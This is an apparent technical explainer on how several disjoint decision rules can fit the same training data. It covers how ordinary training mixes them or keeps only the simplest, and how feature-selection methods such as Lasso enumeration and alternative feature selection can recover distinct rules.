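# Recovering distinct explanations of a classifier's decisions by feature selection

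## What does it mean for two decision rules to use different features?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns a label, such as healthy or ill. Each number is a feature, which might be a blood measurement or the activity of one gene in medicine, and is usually the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. A decision rule is any such function, whether a doctor wrote it down or a computer fitted it to examples. Several accurate rules often fit the same examples, and sometimes they have no features in common. Feature selection, the search for a small set of features that still predicts the label, can then separate these rules.

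To define "no features in common" precisely, we first need to define when a rule depends on a feature. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives the standard definition for inputs made of bits, in which a function depends on a coordinate if flipping only that coordinate changes the output for some input. Similarly, when the inputs are measurements, a rule depends on a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels. One such pair is enough, and it can lie anywhere in the space of possible inputs, including regions with no collected data.

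Two rules are disjoint if they depend on no features in common. Suppose one rule raises an alarm when a patient's blood urea nitrogen is high, and another raises it when creatinine is high. These rules are disjoint, but their alarms will often go off together because, as Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) note in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, both measurements are signs of kidney failure.

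### Data that several rules fit

The agreement region of two rules is the set of inputs on which they return the same label. Suppose every training example comes from this region and one rule labels them all correctly. Then the other rule does too. Both rules also make zero errors on a held-out test set from the same source, and even a million more examples from that source would not distinguish the two rules.

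The same problem arises for rules that are only nearly right. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) consider all functions whose expected loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) on the training distribution is at most some small ε. Any two of these functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so examples from it give no reason to prefer either one. In their running example, the photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule about the animal and a rule about the background both classify every photograph correctly. A labelled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish the two rules, but the data contain none. In a real case, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain, which makes it less accurate for patients who have not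 yet been treated, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

When the rules are disjoint, any two inputs in the agreement region that differ in just one feature have the same label. At most one rule depends on that feature, so at least one rule gives both inputs the same label, and since the rules agree on both inputs, the other does too. Data from the agreement region therefore contain no pair of inputs that differ in one feature and have different labels, which is the kind of pair that would reveal that a rule depends on that feature.

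### Feature selection

Feature selection (also called variable selection) means choosing a few features from which a model can still predict the label well. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, illustrate the need for it with gene data: typically fewer than 100 patients, and between 6,000 and 60,000 measured genes for each. Bach (2023), in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection*, follows the usual division into three families. Filter methods score features without training a prediction model, for instance by their correlation with the label. Wrapper methods train a model on each candidate set and compare how well the models predict. Embedded methods select features in the course of training itself, and the best-known example is the Lasso, which Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection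 via the Lasso*. It fits a linear model by minimising the squared error, subject to the constraint that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to no more than a bound t:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

Here yᵢ is the outcome of case i, xᵢⱼ is its value of feature j, and βⱼ is the coefficient of that feature. With two features, the permitted coefficients form a square standing on one corner. The curves of equal error are ellipses around the unconstrained solution, and the Lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the square touches it. Sometimes that point is a corner, where one coefficient is exactly zero and its feature drops out of the model. Ridge regression, an older method, bounds the sum of the squared coefficients instead. Its permitted region is a disc, which has no corners, so coefficients shrink but rarely become exactly zero.

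All these methods look for one good set of features. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that a set of features useful for prediction may leave out many others that are relevant but redundant. A second rule may depend on one of those redundant features. Bach warns that treating the selected set as the only explanation is misleading when other sets predict about as well.

### Three pairs of rules in the plane

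Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, constructed three small data sets that show when selecting features can isolate a rule. Each has two features, x and y, running from −10 to 10, and a pair of functions f₁ and f₂. A positive value means label 1 and a negative value label 0. Training points come only from the region where f₁ and f₂ have the same sign. The pairs are:

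- **Axis-aligned:** f₁ = x and f₂ = y
- **Rotated by 60 degrees:** f₁ = ½x + (√3/2)y and f₂ = −(√3/2)x + ½y
- **Quadratic:** f₁ = 2xy and f₂ = x² − y²

For the axis-aligned pair, the agreement region consists of the upper right quadrant, with label 1, and the lower left, with label 0. Many rules that use both features fit every point in this region, including x + y > 0 and 3x + y > 0. If y is removed, every remaining example with positive x has label 1 and every example with negative x has label 0, so the only rule that fits is x > 0. If x is removed instead, the only rule that fits is y > 0. Removing either feature therefore excludes rules that combine the two and recovers one of the original rules.

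This no longer works if the picture is rotated so that label 1 fills the wedge from 60 to 150 degrees, measured counterclockwise from the x-axis, and label 0 fills the opposite wedge. Each function now depends on both features, so deleting either feature leaves neither function intact. If the training points are spread evenly over the agreement region, the best guess from x alone (label 1 when x is negative) is right about 71% of the time.

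With y alone the outcome is odder, and more of a trap. The rule y > 0 fits every training point. A line of algebra gives the reason:

y = (√3/2)f₁ + ½f₂

Both weights are positive, so y is positive wherever f₁ and f₂ both are, and negative wherever both are negative. A feature-selection method would therefore return y with a perfect score, even though y > 0 is neither of the two rules. Over the whole square, it agrees with f₁ on about 86% of inputs and with f₂ on about 64%. We can't tell from the data that it is wrong, because it fits them as well as the rules that generated them. Geometry distinguishes f₁ and f₂ from the other straight-line rules that fit these data, since they are the only two whose boundaries meet at a right angle.

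Feature selection fails more clearly on the quadratic pair. At distance r from the origin and angle θ, the functions are r² sin 2θ and r² cos 2θ, so the agreement region consists of four 45-degree wedges with alternating labels. On the vertical line through a positive value of x, label 1 covers the stretch from y = 0 to y = x, of length x, and label 0 covers the stretch from y = −10 to y = −x, of length 10 − x. The best guess from x alone is therefore label 1 whenever x is more than 5 away from zero. For evenly spread points, that guess is right 75% of the time, and no rule on x alone can do better. The same calculation for y gives 75%. Any accurate rule therefore needs both features, and a rule that has both can be f₁, f₂ or any mixture of them that fits.

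The gradient of a function lists its rate of change in each feature. In all three pairs, the gradients of f₁ and f₂ are at right angles at every point. For the quadratic pair, they are (2y, 2x) and (2x, −2y), whose dot product is 4xy − 4xy = 0. Ross and colleagues call such functions locally independent, and they used this property to train networks that recovered all three pairs fairly well. Disjoint functions are always locally independent, because at least one of the two gradients has a zero component in each coordinate. The rotated and quadratic pairs are locally independent but not disjoint.

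### Independent outputs

Disjointness also has a statistical consequence. Let the input features be statistically independent, and let f and g depend only on the features in disjoint sets S and T, respectively.

The features in S, taken together, are then independent of the features in T. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so P(f = a and g = b) = P(f = a) · P(g = b) for all labels a and b.

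Knowing one rule's label then doesn't help you guess the other's. For the axis-aligned pair on the full square, each of the four label combinations has probability one quarter.

The converse is false, because two rules can give independent labels while using the same features. Both rules in the rotated pair depend on both x and y. When x and y are drawn independently and uniformly from −10 to 10, a quarter turn about the centre maps the square onto itself and carries each combination of labels to the next. So all four combinations again have probability one quarter, which makes the labels independent.

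The values of f₁ and f₂, however, are not independent on the square, because f₁ reaches its maximum only at the corner (10, 10), where f₂ must be about −3.7. If x and y instead follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, the cloud of points looks the same from every direction, and f₁ and f₂ are independent too. No other distribution of independent x and y makes the rotated pair independent. Ross and colleagues also suggest restricting the input space to a rotated rectangle, but then x and y are no longer independent.

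Disagreement between two decision rules does not show that they use different features. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule and its exact opposite, which disagree on every input but depend on the same features.

The two-line proof assumes independent inputs, but real measurements are seldom independent. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) compares rules from models trained on different portions of the same data. On the WDBC data set, it reports 733 pairs of rules that pick out largely the same cases with the same direction of effect. Its examples include rules built from different features.

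### Explaining the data and explaining a model

Suppose a model trained on the axis-aligned data computes x > 0. The rules that fit the data include x > 0, y > 0 and many mixtures of the two, whether or not anyone trains a model. This model uses only x, even though y also predicts every label in the data perfectly. The literature often conflates the question of which rules fit the data with the question of which features a particular model uses.

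In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how the confusion arises in practice with Shapley values, a method that divides a model's output for one case among its features. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in expected output from revealing each one. At each step it has to fill in the features not yet revealed. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the revealed features, while the observational version uses values that tend to occur with the revealed ones in the data.

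The choice between interventional and observational values can determine whether a feature gets any credit. The team trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance. Observational values gave it some, because it correlates with features the model uses. Similarly, an observational explanation of the model x > 0 would credit y on the axis-aligned data, because learning that y is positive makes label 1 certain in that data.

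Chen and colleagues argue that the interventional and observational versions suit different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. When they simulated applicants who set their highest-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model. For that case, the team used real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso model. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, since the Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group and the observational values also give credit to the others.

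When a model can't be queried, explanations of it can only be true to the data. This is the case for *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance from only the data and the model's predictions, without querying the model on new inputs. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that even with access to a model, the usual importance measures describe only that model and not others that do equally well. The remedy it reviews is to compute a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set, meaning all models of a chosen class whose loss is close to the best.

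Such a survey answers the question about the data but can mislead about any single model. If we average feature importance over the models x > 0 and y > 0, both features look moderately important, though each model depends entirely on one of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether any single fitted model contains the full list of genes that practitioners report.

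## What does ordinary training learn when several rules fit?

Ordinary training produces one model with a low average loss on the training examples. When several disjoint rules fit those examples equally well and are about equally easy to learn, the model usually mixes them, so its output depends on features from several rules at once. When one rule is much easier to learn than the others, neural networks tend to use only that rule.

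### Why a linear model mixes

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, that are both at least m for every example of class 1 and at most −m for every example of class 0. Either feature separates the classes by itself. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If some example has x₁ exactly equal to m or −m, the boundary x₁ = 0 has margin m. For the diagonal boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0, the distance to any example is

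|x₁ + x₂| / √2 ≥ 2m / √2 = √2·m

Using both features therefore widens the margin by at least 41%. With k such features, the same calculation gives km/√k = √k·m, so a hundred features widen it tenfold. If the data include the points (m, m) and (−m, −m), no boundary can have a wider margin than the diagonal, because these points are 2√2·m apart and the margin can be at most half that distance.

Now suppose the two features have different gaps, with the first always at least m₁ from zero and the second at least m₂. If the data again include the two corner points, the widest boundary has weights in the ratio m₁ to m₂ and a margin of √(m₁² + m₂²). The feature with the smaller gap gets a smaller weight, but its weight is never zero.

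Ordinary training can favour a wide margin even when the loss has no explicit margin term. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, has a loss of log(1 + e⁻ˢ) on each example, where s is the model's score in favour of the correct label. Once every example is on the right side of the boundary, larger weights still reduce this loss. As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest scores come to account for nearly all the remaining loss, and further training turns the boundary away from them. Gradient descent trains the model by adjusting the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear boundary can separate the data, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin. This convergence is very slow, so training may stop well before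 reaching that direction.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain why such models do well on new data, since a large margin comes with a guarantee on the error rate. But the guarantee covers only new data from the same source, not inputs outside the agreement region, where a mixture can differ from every rule that went into it.

### How a penalty divides the weight

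Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, and the form of the penalty affects whether a model mixes. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the model needs a total weight s > 0 on the pair. Any weights a and b with a + b = s give the same predictions. An L2 penalty, the kind used in ridge regression, adds the squares:

a² + b² = s²/2 + (a − b)²/2

For a fixed total weight a + b = s, the sum of squares a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals s²/2. It equals s² when all the weight is on one copy. An L1 penalty, used in the Lasso, adds the absolute values instead. That sum is s whenever neither weight is negative, so (s, 0), (0, s) and (s/2, s/2) all have the same penalty.

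When several rules fit equally well, the one the Lasso returns can depend on details of the software. Breheny, in lecture notes for a University of Iowa course on high-dimensional data, warns that an algorithm that updates one weight at a time can give different answers if the features are in a different order.

Units of measurement can also determine which rule training learns. If the second feature is c times the first, with c greater than 1, the L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the second, because a smaller weight there gives the same output. The L2 penalty still splits the weight between the first and second features, in the ratio 1 to c. Rescaling a column can therefore change which feature a Lasso model keeps, which is a good reason to put features on a common scale before training.

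The margin calculation also depends on how the weights are measured. If |w₁| + |w₂| is fixed at 1, the guaranteed minimum score for the correct class is m, whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or an even mixture. The √2 advantage of mixing comes from measuring weights by their squares. An L1 penalty removes that advantage, but it doesn't by itself favour a single rule.

### Four rules in eight dimensions

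Ross and colleagues tested whether familiar models mix rules when any one rule would fit the data. Their inputs had eight features, each ranging from −20 to 20, and each of four rules used a separate pair of features. All the training examples came from the region where the four rules give the same label.

They trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a decision tree (a branching series of threshold tests), a random forest (a vote among many trees) and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by a wide margin. They then scored each model against each rule separately.

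| Accuracy on | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rule 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rule 3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rule 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A model that had learned only one rule would score 1.00 on that rule, but no model scores above 0.77 on any of the four rules. Ross and colleagues conclude that all four models learned dense combinations of almost all the rules.

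If four independent rules each assign label 1 half the time, a majority vote among them, with ties broken at random, matches each rule on 11/16 of inputs, or about 69%. The models' average scores across the four rules are lower, from about 0.57 to 0.64. So they probably match the rules less well than an even blend would, and outside the training region some of their behaviour follows none of the rules. The models also mix the rules unevenly. Logistic regression scores 0.49 on rule 4, about what we'd expect from a model that doesn't use that rule.

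People often choose logistic regression and decision trees because they can read the result. Here the resulting formula or tree fits the training data almost perfectly but corresponds to no single rule. Ordinary neural networks also mixed the rules, although Ross and colleagues recovered all four by penalizing the networks' gradients.

### When a network keeps only the easiest rule

Training behaves differently when the rules differ greatly in difficulty. Standard training tends to find simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how extreme it can be. In one of the paper's data sets, each example has 50 coordinates, and each coordinate predicts the label perfectly. A single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes occupy five alternating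 bands, so a rule needs at least four linear pieces to separate them.

To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the team replaced some coordinates' values with ones drawn at random from other examples, which breaks their connection with the label. Randomising the first coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 others changed none of their predictions, and the result was the same with 249 banded coordinates. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the team deleted the first coordinate.

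This need not contradict the margin argument, even though using all d coordinates would give a margin that grows like √d. The result on logistic regression concerns linear models, which can combine features as soon as training begins, whereas a network has to learn a banded rule before it can combine that rule with other features.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the first coordinate is −1 or 1 according to the label, the second is 0 for one class and −1 or 1 for the other, and the rest are noise. A straight-line trend in the second coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label, so using that coordinate helps little early in training. The theorem shows that the weights on the second coordinate stay close to their starting values, while those on the first end up larger by a factor of roughly √d. This holds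 even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on the first coordinate.

Their best-known test uses images that stack a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10. In class 0 the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car, and in class 1 the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. The two halves share no pixels, so a digit rule and a vehicle rule are disjoint. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs did not change their accuracy, while randomising the digits reduced it to chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

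Randomising measures the effect on typical images, so it can't rule out that a vehicle pixel changes the output for some unusual input, which would count as dependence in the strict sense. For practical purposes, though, these networks relied on only one rule.

Later work found the same preference. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a ResNet-18 was trained on similar stacked images with the photographs' labels, but its predictions matched the digits about 99% of the time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) repeated the car-and-truck test with a plain four-layer network. The network misclassified nearly every image when the digits were swapped between classes, but swapping the vehicles made no difference. Training with Muon, a recent algorithm designed to make use of weaker signals, did not help.

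Yunis then trained the network repeatedly from scratch. After each round, he recorded the three strongest input directions in each layer's weights and blocked all later rounds from using them. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the network was relying on the vehicles. Validation error also rose, because the remaining signals were harder to use. The vehicle rule had always been available in the data, but training reached it only after Yunis blocked the easier signals. His blocking method failed on larger networks.

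Simplicity bias can even lead networks to learn a less accurate rule. Shah and colleagues made the first coordinate noisy, so it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while banded coordinates still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not change this.

### How an easy rule blocks a harder one

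*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks how two rules that share no features compete during training. The inputs are strings of d values, each −1 or 1. The correct rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives label 1 when the first two values differ. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples.

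Weights on both rules grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets a head start larger by a factor of about √d. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently using the shortcut alone. These examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is far below 1/log d, the network ends up giving the shortcut's answer on almost every input, both where the shortcut is right and where it is wrong. This happens even with enough training to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

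The network can learn both rules when there are more exceptions to the shortcut. In simulations with d = 100 and a larger λ, several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500, while a separate group of units kept the shortcut. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

In a simplified model of one unit, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that contradict the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 when λ is 0.1 and 0.09 when λ is 0.01, and it falls towards zero as these exceptions disappear. Data drawn only from the agreement region contain no exceptions, so they do the least to make a network learn the harder rule.

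### What decides the outcome

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the competition into a formula. They treat learning as data compression: a model costs L bits to describe, plus ℓ bits for each of N labels that it predicts imperfectly. They estimate L from how much extra loss a network suffers before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. If rule 1 is simpler and rule 2 predicts better, rule 2 gives the shorter total description once

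N > (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

A rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler one, but saves a tenth of a bit per example, becomes worthwhile after 10,000 examples. If both rules predict the training labels perfectly, the more complex rule saves nothing, so no amount of data will make it worthwhile.

The formula also suggests why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using the noisy coordinate. That coordinate carries no information about the label on a tenth of the examples, so a perfect rule saves only about 0.1 bits per example relative to the noisy rule, compared with 1 bit relative to guessing. Replacing the noisy rule should therefore take roughly ten times as much data as learning the bands from scratch.

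Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of digits in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark each helped to predict the label. As they added data, networks switched from colour to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, using both signals near the switching point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. So networks can also mix rules of unequal difficulty when there is just enough data for them to start learning the harder one.

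A network's architecture affects which rules are easy for it to learn. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared Transformers, the networks behind current language models, with plain fully connected networks. Each rule had its own block of bits and depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of that block was odd. Larger blocks made a rule harder to learn. Transformers handled noisy labels better than the plain networks did, but handled large blocks worse.

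In one experiment, five easy rules were each right 60% of the time and a sixth rule was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both plain networks and Transformers generally failed to use the perfect rule once its block reached ten bits. Given fresh examples at every step, the plain networks improved, but the Transformers often got worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

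A penalty has less influence when some rules are much harder to learn than others. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with an L2 penalty still relied on the simplest rule, even though that penalty would divide the weight evenly between two identical features. The penalty splits weight evenly only when both features are already useful to the model, and a banded coordinate is of no use until the network has learned its bands. Training several networks independently and averaging their predictions did not help either, because each had learned the same simple rule.

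## How does feature selection find several rules?

The simplest way to look for disjoint rules is to repeat ordinary feature selection. Each round selects a small set of features that predicts the label, fits a model to them, and deletes them from the data. The process stops when the remaining features no longer predict the label well. No feature can appear in two rounds, so the fitted models are disjoint. On the axis-aligned data described earlier, one round returns x and the other returns y. A successful second round shows that another rule fits the data, but it doesn't show that any existing model uses that rule.

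### How deletion can destroy a rule

A later round of feature selection can recover a rule only if earlier rounds deleted none of its features. Suppose one rule uses {x₁, x₂}, another uses {x₃, x₄}, and the first round selects {x₁, x₃}. Deleting these two features removes one input from each rule, so no later round can recover either rule.

Feature selection can easily mix features from different rules when each rule has one strong feature and one weak one. Suppose one rule gives label 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and the other when 2x₃ + x₄ > 0. Suppose also that the four features are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and that we keep only the inputs on which the two rules agree. The signs of x₁ and x₃ then each match the label on 87.5% of inputs, while the signs of x₂ and x₄ each match it on only 62.5%. A method that scores each feature by itself and keeps the best two therefore returns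 {x₁, x₃}.

The mistake is hard to notice because the best rule on x₁ and x₃ is right about 96% of the time. In the next round, the best rule on x₂ and x₄ is right only 67% of the time. We would conclude that these data have one good explanation and one poor one, although two perfect rules fit them.

Scoring every pair of features solves the problem here, because only two of the six pairs, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, allow perfect prediction. Each is a Markov boundary, a minimal set of features that, once known, makes the other features uninformative about the label. But with 20,000 genes there are about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples, so practical methods have to avoid trying them all.

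A selection can also be too large. If the first round returns all four features, as a Lasso with a weak penalty might, no features remain for the second round, and the fitted model probably mixes the two rules.

### Features that predict only in combination

Scoring features one at a time fails on XOR, the rule that gives label 1 when two bits differ. Suppose all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. Half the inputs with x₁ = 0 have label 1, and so do half the inputs with x₁ = 1, so knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of x₂. Any score that compares one feature with the label, such as correlation, is therefore zero for both features, even though together they determine the label.

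In a finite sample, the scores differ from zero by chance. If the data also contain 1,000 irrelevant random bits, the two XOR bits are no more likely than any others to score highest. The chance that they get the two highest scores is about one in 500,000.

With two disjoint XOR rules, on {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, the agreement region contains eight of the sixteen possible inputs. If these eight are equally common, no single feature helps predict the label. Of the six pairs, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} each determine the label, and the other four predict it no better than chance. A search over pairs therefore finds both rules at once, but a search that starts from the best single feature has no basis for choosing its first feature.

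Searching backwards can help. The search starts with a model on all four features and removes x₁, then x₂, because the label is still predictable from x₃ and x₄. Removing x₃ or x₄ after that would ruin the predictions, so the search stops at {x₃, x₄}. Deleting those features and starting again from x₁ and x₂ recovers the other rule. However, the model has to learn the XOR rule while all the irrelevant features are still present, which may take far more data.

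Bach points out a related problem with importance scores from a trained model. A score can reflect how useful a feature is alongside other features, so it may no longer hold once a search excludes them.

### Listing Lasso solutions in order

The Lasso weighs all features jointly, although as a linear model it can't represent XOR. Hara and Maehara (2017), in *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection*, showed how to make it list many sets of features, from the best downwards. They use the version of the Lasso that adds a penalty to the squared error instead of limiting the coefficients:

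L(β) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + ρ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

A larger ρ gives fewer non-zero coefficients. The algorithm keeps its candidate solutions in a heap, a data structure that makes it quick to take out the one with the lowest value of L. Alongside each solution, the heap stores the features that the fit was allowed to use. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit the Lasso with all features allowed, and put the solution in the heap.
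2. Take out the solution with the lowest L, and output it if its set of selected features is new.
3. For each feature that this solution selected, refit the Lasso with that feature forbidden as well, and put the result in the heap.
4. Return to step 2.

Forbidding a feature is useful only if the current solution selects it, because forbidding a feature with a coefficient of zero leaves the same solution optimal. The algorithm keeps a record of the features it has already branched on, so that it doesn't repeat the work of forbidding a and then b by forbidding b and then a.

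Suppose the first fit selects {a, b} with L = 10.0. Forbidding a gives {b, c} with L = 10.2, and forbidding b gives {a, d} with L = 10.5. The algorithm outputs {b, c} next and branches from it. Forbidding both a and b gives {c, d} with L = 10.6, and forbidding both a and c gives {b, d} with L = 10.9. The third output is {a, d}, and the fourth is {c, d}, the first set that shares no features with {a, b}.

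The list is always in order of L because each refit allows fewer features than the fit it came from, so it can't reach a lower L. This means no solution that enters the heap later can have a lower L than one that has already left it. Hara and Maehara also proved that the list eventually includes an optimal solution for every possible set of allowed features.

This ordering is a slow way to find disjoint rules. Suppose the first solution selects s features. To reach a solution that uses none of them, the algorithm has to forbid all s. Forbidding only some of them restricts the problem less, so the best solution is at least as good and comes earlier or ties. The s features have 2ˢ subsets that could be forbidden, or about 35 trillion when s is 45, though many of these may lead to the same solution. Deleting all 45 features and refitting once gives the best disjoint solution.

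The first solutions can perform almost equally well. Hara and Maehara used data on thale cress, a small plant common in genetics research, to predict the activity of FLC, a gene related to flowering. After removing incomplete records, they had 167 plants and 216,130 genetic features, and they trained on 134 of the plants. The first 50 solutions all had values of L within 0.05% of the best, and their test errors differed from the best solution's by at most 2%.

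These 50 solutions overlap too much to count as 50 separate explanations. The best solution used 45 features and the 34th used 39, and they shared 37. They overlapped this much even though Hara and Maehara had modified the algorithm to produce more varied solutions, by not branching on features with very small coefficients. The list was still useful in practice, because the solutions after the 30th had lower test errors than the first.

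A second experiment, on newsgroup posts about IBM and Mac hardware, makes the replacements easier to interpret. The Lasso selected 39 of 11,648 words to distinguish the two groups. In later solutions, "drive" replaced "bios", and "040" and "clock" replaced "quadra" and "centris", two Mac model names. The rule stayed largely the same, so these substitutions show which words can stand in for one another but don't provide a second rule with its own words.

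Hara and Maehara also proved that if a sparse linear model generated the data, a long enough list contains a solution that uses only features from that model, though the list may have to be very long when features are collinear. The theorem doesn't identify that solution, so choosing it requires another criterion, such as test error or how easy the solution is to interpret.

### Requiring the sets to differ

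Instead of hoping that a list contains different sets, we can demand them. Bach calls this alternative feature selection, and measures the difference between two sets F and G with the Dice dissimilarity:

d(F, G) = 1 − 2·|F ∩ G| / (|F| + |G|)

Here |F| is the number of features in F, and F ∩ G contains the features that F and G share. The dissimilarity is 0 for identical sets and 1 for disjoint ones. For the first and 34th Lasso solutions on the plant data, it is 1 − 74/84, or about 0.12. The user chooses a threshold τ, and every pair of sets must have a dissimilarity of at least τ. If all sets contain k features, any two can share at most (1 − τ)k features.

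Sequential search finds one set at a time. Let sⱼ be 1 if the new set includes feature j and 0 if it doesn't, and let qⱼ be a score for the quality of that feature. The search then solves this problem:

maximise Σⱼ qⱼsⱼ subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = k and Σⱼ sⱼs̄ⱼ ≤ (1 − τ)k for every earlier set s̄

This is an integer linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear and its unknowns are whole numbers. Standard solvers can find the best solution or prove that none exists. When τ = 1, the last constraint excludes every feature used before, so sequential search becomes the select-and-delete procedure.

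Simultaneous search chooses all the sets together, so the overlap between two sets now involves products of two unknowns, sⱼs′ⱼ, which are not linear. Bach replaces each product with a new variable tⱼ, also 0 or 1, and adds three constraints: tⱼ ≤ sⱼ, tⱼ ≤ s′ⱼ and tⱼ ≥ sⱼ + s′ⱼ − 1. These make tⱼ equal to 1 exactly when both sets include feature j. Every pair of sets needs its own variables, so the problem grows quickly with the number of sets.

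Suppose four features have qualities 9, 8, 3 and 2, and the goal is to find two disjoint sets of two. Sequential search first takes 9 and 8, which total 17, and leaves 3 and 2, which total 5. Simultaneous search can instead maximise the quality of the worse set by pairing 9 with 2 and 8 with 3, so that both sets total 11.

Balancing the sets in this way is much harder in general than finding disjoint sets that only maximise the sum of the qualities. It resembles dividing jobs of different lengths among several machines so that they share the work evenly. Bach uses this connection to prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of features. Maximising the sum only requires sorting the features by quality and filling the sets from the top, which takes time proportional to n log n for n features.

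Greedy Balancing is a quick method that doesn't always find the best balance. It goes through the features from best to worst and adds each to the set with the lowest total among those that still have room. In the example above, it puts 9 in one set and 8 in the other, then adds 3 to the 8 and 2 to the 9, which gives the balanced answer.

When features are scored one at a time, the scores don't show which features belong to the same rule, so neither sequential nor balanced search can take this into account. If the features with qualities 9 and 8 form one rule and those with 3 and 2 form another, sequential search finds both rules and balanced search splits them. If the rules pair 9 with 2 and 8 with 3, the reverse happens.

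In the earlier example with the rules 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 2x₃ + x₄ > 0, balancing would put one strong and one weak feature in each set. But {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃} have the same totals as the correct sets, so the objective doesn't favour the correct ones. A search needs to measure how well features predict together. Wrapper methods do this, but they require many more computations.

### How much quality is lost

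Bach tested alternative feature selection on 30 data sets, each with 106 to 9,822 cases and 15 to 168 features. Each selected feature set contained five or ten features. Bach trained a decision tree on each feature set and measured its predictive performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

Before any requirement to differ was added, the average coefficient was 0.47 when the search scored features one at a time by mutual information, a measure of how much information each feature gives about the label. It was 0.53 both with scores from a decision tree trained on all the features and with a wrapper method. Scoring features one at a time therefore did fairly well on these data, although taking other features into account helped.

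The search method had little effect on the sets' average quality but a large effect on running time. With scores from a decision tree, sets of five features and up to five alternatives, sequential search took 0.03 seconds on average. Simultaneous search took 19 seconds when it maximised the sum of the qualities and 30 seconds when it maximised the minimum. When it maximised the sum, the time rose from 0.02 seconds for one alternative to 92 seconds for five. Simultaneous search made the sets' training scores more even, but much of this advantage disappeared on test data.

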